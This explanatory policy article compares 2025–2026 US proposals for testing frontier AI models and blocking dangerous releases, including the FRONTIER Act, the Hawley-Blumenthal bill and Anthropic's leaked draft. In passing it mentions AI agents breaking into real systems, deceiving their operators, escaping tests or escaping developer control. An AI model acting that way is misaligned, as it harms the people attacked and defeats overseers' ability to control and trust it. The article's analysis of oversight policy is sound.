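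At $250,000 a specialist, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, before any computing costs. Stein and colleagues thought that testing one new model a month could take 40 to 400 people, so $20 million might be too little for the government's main tester. Congress might not provide even that much, because an authorisation only allows it to provide the money later.

In the Senate, the Indiana Republican Todd Young has a bill that would also write the centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but neither bill appears to require developers to submit their models.

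### Licensed verifiers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more ambitious plan on 4 June, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The centre would license private verification organisations, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The verifier would check whether a company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that audits would take place twice a year, with extra ones whenever the centre's director asked. The centre would get $100 million a year for three years, plus fees.

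In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such an override. Trahan wrote that she came to support a bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, later gave the main argument for using them, which is that the law would set one public standard while competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law.

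The override drew the strongest criticism. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). House Democrats' AI commission found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Some in the industry found it too strict, objecting to an "aggressive auditing regime" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

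On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised version of the draft's frontier AI rules. The bill does not mention the US centre. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, would license verifiers. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need a licensed verifier. Smaller frontier developers would have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois.

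The override of state laws became narrower but no longer expires. It now covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so it would displace the audits that Illinois has ordered.

The bill improves on the Illinois law in two ways. At least every six months, a verifier would send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not redact the government's copy. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the developer would still choose its verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient.

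The verifier would also have to make a judgement that is only partly technical. Under the bill, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model could bring forward new cancer treatments but would slightly raise the chance of an engineered pandemic. Evaluators can estimate how much the model helps people develop treatments or engineer a pandemic, but it is a political question how much extra pandemic risk the public should accept for better cancer treatment. The bill would leave much of the answer to a private firm that the developer had picked, though the under secretary could narrow the firm's discretion by setting minimum requirements.

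The bill gives verifiers a right to see whatever they reasonably need, but gives the government only their reports and supporting material. The centre's evaluators would still need the developer's consent to test the model. If Commerce doubted a verifier's result, it could order another assessment, but only from a licensed verifier. Officials would therefore find it hard to check whether the verifiers as a group were missing something.

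### The Department of Energy as tester

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) would have the government do the testing. They introduced it in September 2025 and pressed for a vote a year later, after AI agents had broken into real systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

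The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. No other American proposal would give government testers as strong a right of access.

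A developer that had cooperated could still release its model after a bad result. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. The senators designed the programme to gather evidence first, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

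In Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the sponsors stressed national security, civil liberties and protection for workers. The U.S. Senate's earlier *Department of Energy AI Act* gives a more practical case for choosing the Department of Energy. According to the bill, the department has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and runs classified computers for maintaining nuclear weapons. Its staff could also check a model's answers against nuclear secrets.

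Under the same bill, the department would use AI for its own work in science, energy and national security. This could create a conflict of interest like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, from which the department inherited its work on developing nuclear technology.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) criticised the bill for providing no new money and predicted that compulsory disclosure with heavy fines would grow into full regulation. That could happen without another law, because the bill does not define when a developer has finished taking part, so officials could delay a launch by repeatedly asking for more material. A power to block models on stated grounds, with a right of appeal, would be fairer to developers than open-ended requests for documents.

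### Cantwell's mixture of testers

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored Young's bill for voluntary standards, but her own framework, published on 7 October, goes much further. It would have NIST set safety standards for frontier models, including open ones, and require continuous testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards.

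A committee aide said the choice of tester should depend on the risk. Testing whether a system can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while an outside group might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape from tests. This is close to Stein and colleagues' advice, and it means no single body has to be good at everything.

But the framework consists of six principles with no legislative text, and it does not specify who would enforce the standards. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. The framework also relies on NIST to write standards quickly enough to keep up with frontier models, which no standards body has yet managed to do.

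### What the AI companies want

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) and has asked for more funding for the US centre. Anthropic published its own framework the same month and called for the government to be able to block dangerous releases (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Anthropic has reportedly broken with other technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

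On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test developers' models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

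*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported critics' arguments that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also override many state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

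Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that does AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

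Anthropic's preference for a court is understandable, because in June the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models on ninety minutes' notice. A judge would protect a company from an official with a grudge. But the FRONTIER Act also gives some protection against this, through written reasons, a hearing and time limits, and it lets the government act without first winning a lawsuit.

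In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training as well as releases, which would also address the damage a model can do before release. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

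Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the White House adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies can shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Compliance costs of $20 million would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its licensed verifiers.

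In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a different objection to an earlier essay by Amodei. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thought the industry should not write its own rules, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leaked bill supports this objection better than it supports Sacks's, because its rules would have cost little to follow and been hard to strengthen, which would suit any large developer.

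### The case for voluntary testing

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The White House prefers the voluntary, NSA-led reviews that Trump ordered that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and pointed out that China did not intend to hold its own developers back.

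The argument about China is strongest against rules that make developers wait. It applies to Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, and perhaps to the Energy Department programme if officials were slow. It applies much less to the FRONTIER Act, which does not require a verifier's approval before each release. Mandatory testing could also add to the risk of theft, because one department might hold several companies' model weights.

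The best argument for waiting to require audits is that evaluators do not yet know how to do a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues found that nobody could perform the two most demanding levels of audit they described. If Congress required audits now, people might trust a clean report more than they should. However, verifiers would learn faster with a legal right to see internal documents. The FRONTIER Act also allows time to prepare. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable verifier was licensed.

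Another weakness of voluntary testing in the United States is that it has not been entirely voluntary. The administration has used export controls to take some models off the market and has reportedly used less formal means to pull back others. A company under such pressure might be better off with a law that specified what officials could demand and how to challenge them.

### One dangerous model under each proposal

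Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in three weeks. In an uplift study, nine of 20 novices who used the model succeeded at a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen, compared with four of 20 who used only a search engine. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is worrying but not conclusive.

Under a bill that only put the US centre into law, the centre would discover a problem with a model only if the developer had volunteered the model for testing. It could warn the developer and other officials, but the developer would decide whether to launch. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could insist on testing the model, but the developer could still launch it after reading the report. Nobody would have to prove anything under either bill, because neither lets an official rule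 on the result.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that judged the danger imminent would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a temporary order the same day, after a preliminary finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step in an emergency. The order could last up to 45 days.

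The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If both used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the temporary one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Congress would hear about each order within three days, but the secretary would have to publish only the final ones, so the public might not know for six weeks why a launch had stopped.

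The system would work less well if the developer's own staff found the danger. The Act requires quick reports of incidents such as a stolen model or a loss of control, but a dangerous ability does not count as one. Unless the verifier noticed the ability, Commerce might learn about it from a quarterly summary or from the report that the developer must publish at launch.

Anthropic's leaked bill also has a 72-hour deadline, but it starts when the evaluator completes the assessment. If the evaluator discovered the danger on the second day of a three-week assessment, the deadline would fall after the launch. Commerce would then have to prepare its own case and take it to court, and could not halt the release on its own in the meantime.

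The two bills also require very different proof. At a FRONTIER Act hearing, the department would need "adequate evidence". The bill does not define the phrase, but federal purchasing rules, which use it for suspending contractors, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. The novices' results, together with an expert's opinion that the model supplied steps they could not easily find elsewhere, might be enough. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who would have decided differently might still have to uphold it. Before the final order, courts could review the temporary order only on constitutional grounds.

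Under Anthropic's bill, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The developer could bring its own experts to argue that 40 novices were too few and that its safeguards would stop most misuse. The judge might accept that the model probably helps but doubt that an attack is imminent. The judge would also have to weigh the losses to the developer and its users. When evaluators can measure a danger only roughly, these rules could make it nearly impossible to block a model before someone misuses it.

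The FRONTIER Act's lower standard is more suitable for a temporary halt, because wrongly permitting a launch could kill many people, a worse outcome than a developer losing some weeks of sales to a mistaken delay. The act also gives considerable power to one politician, the commerce secretary, who must consult the under secretary for AI security but may ignore the advice. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods. Requiring an assessment by the US centre before any final order, and publishing its conclusion, would make the power harder to misuse.

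### How far the proposals have got

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a release | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codifying the US centre | The centre, by consent | Nobody | House committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act draft | Verifiers licensed by the centre | Courts, if a developer broke the rules | Sponsors revised its frontier rules in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers licensed by Commerce | Commerce secretary | In House committees since July |
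| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Introduced in 2025, awaiting a vote |
| Cantwell framework | Government and outside groups | Undecided | Principles only |
| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified private evaluators | Federal court | Anthropic is revising it |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers | The government | Published as an essay |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

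A separate Senate bill seemed more likely to pass. Semafor described negotiations between Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar as the only viable way to pass a law before 2027. Cruz said their bill would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, and he has separately called for "independent judges" of AI safety. The senators had shown a draft to AI companies and advocacy groups but had not published it. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).
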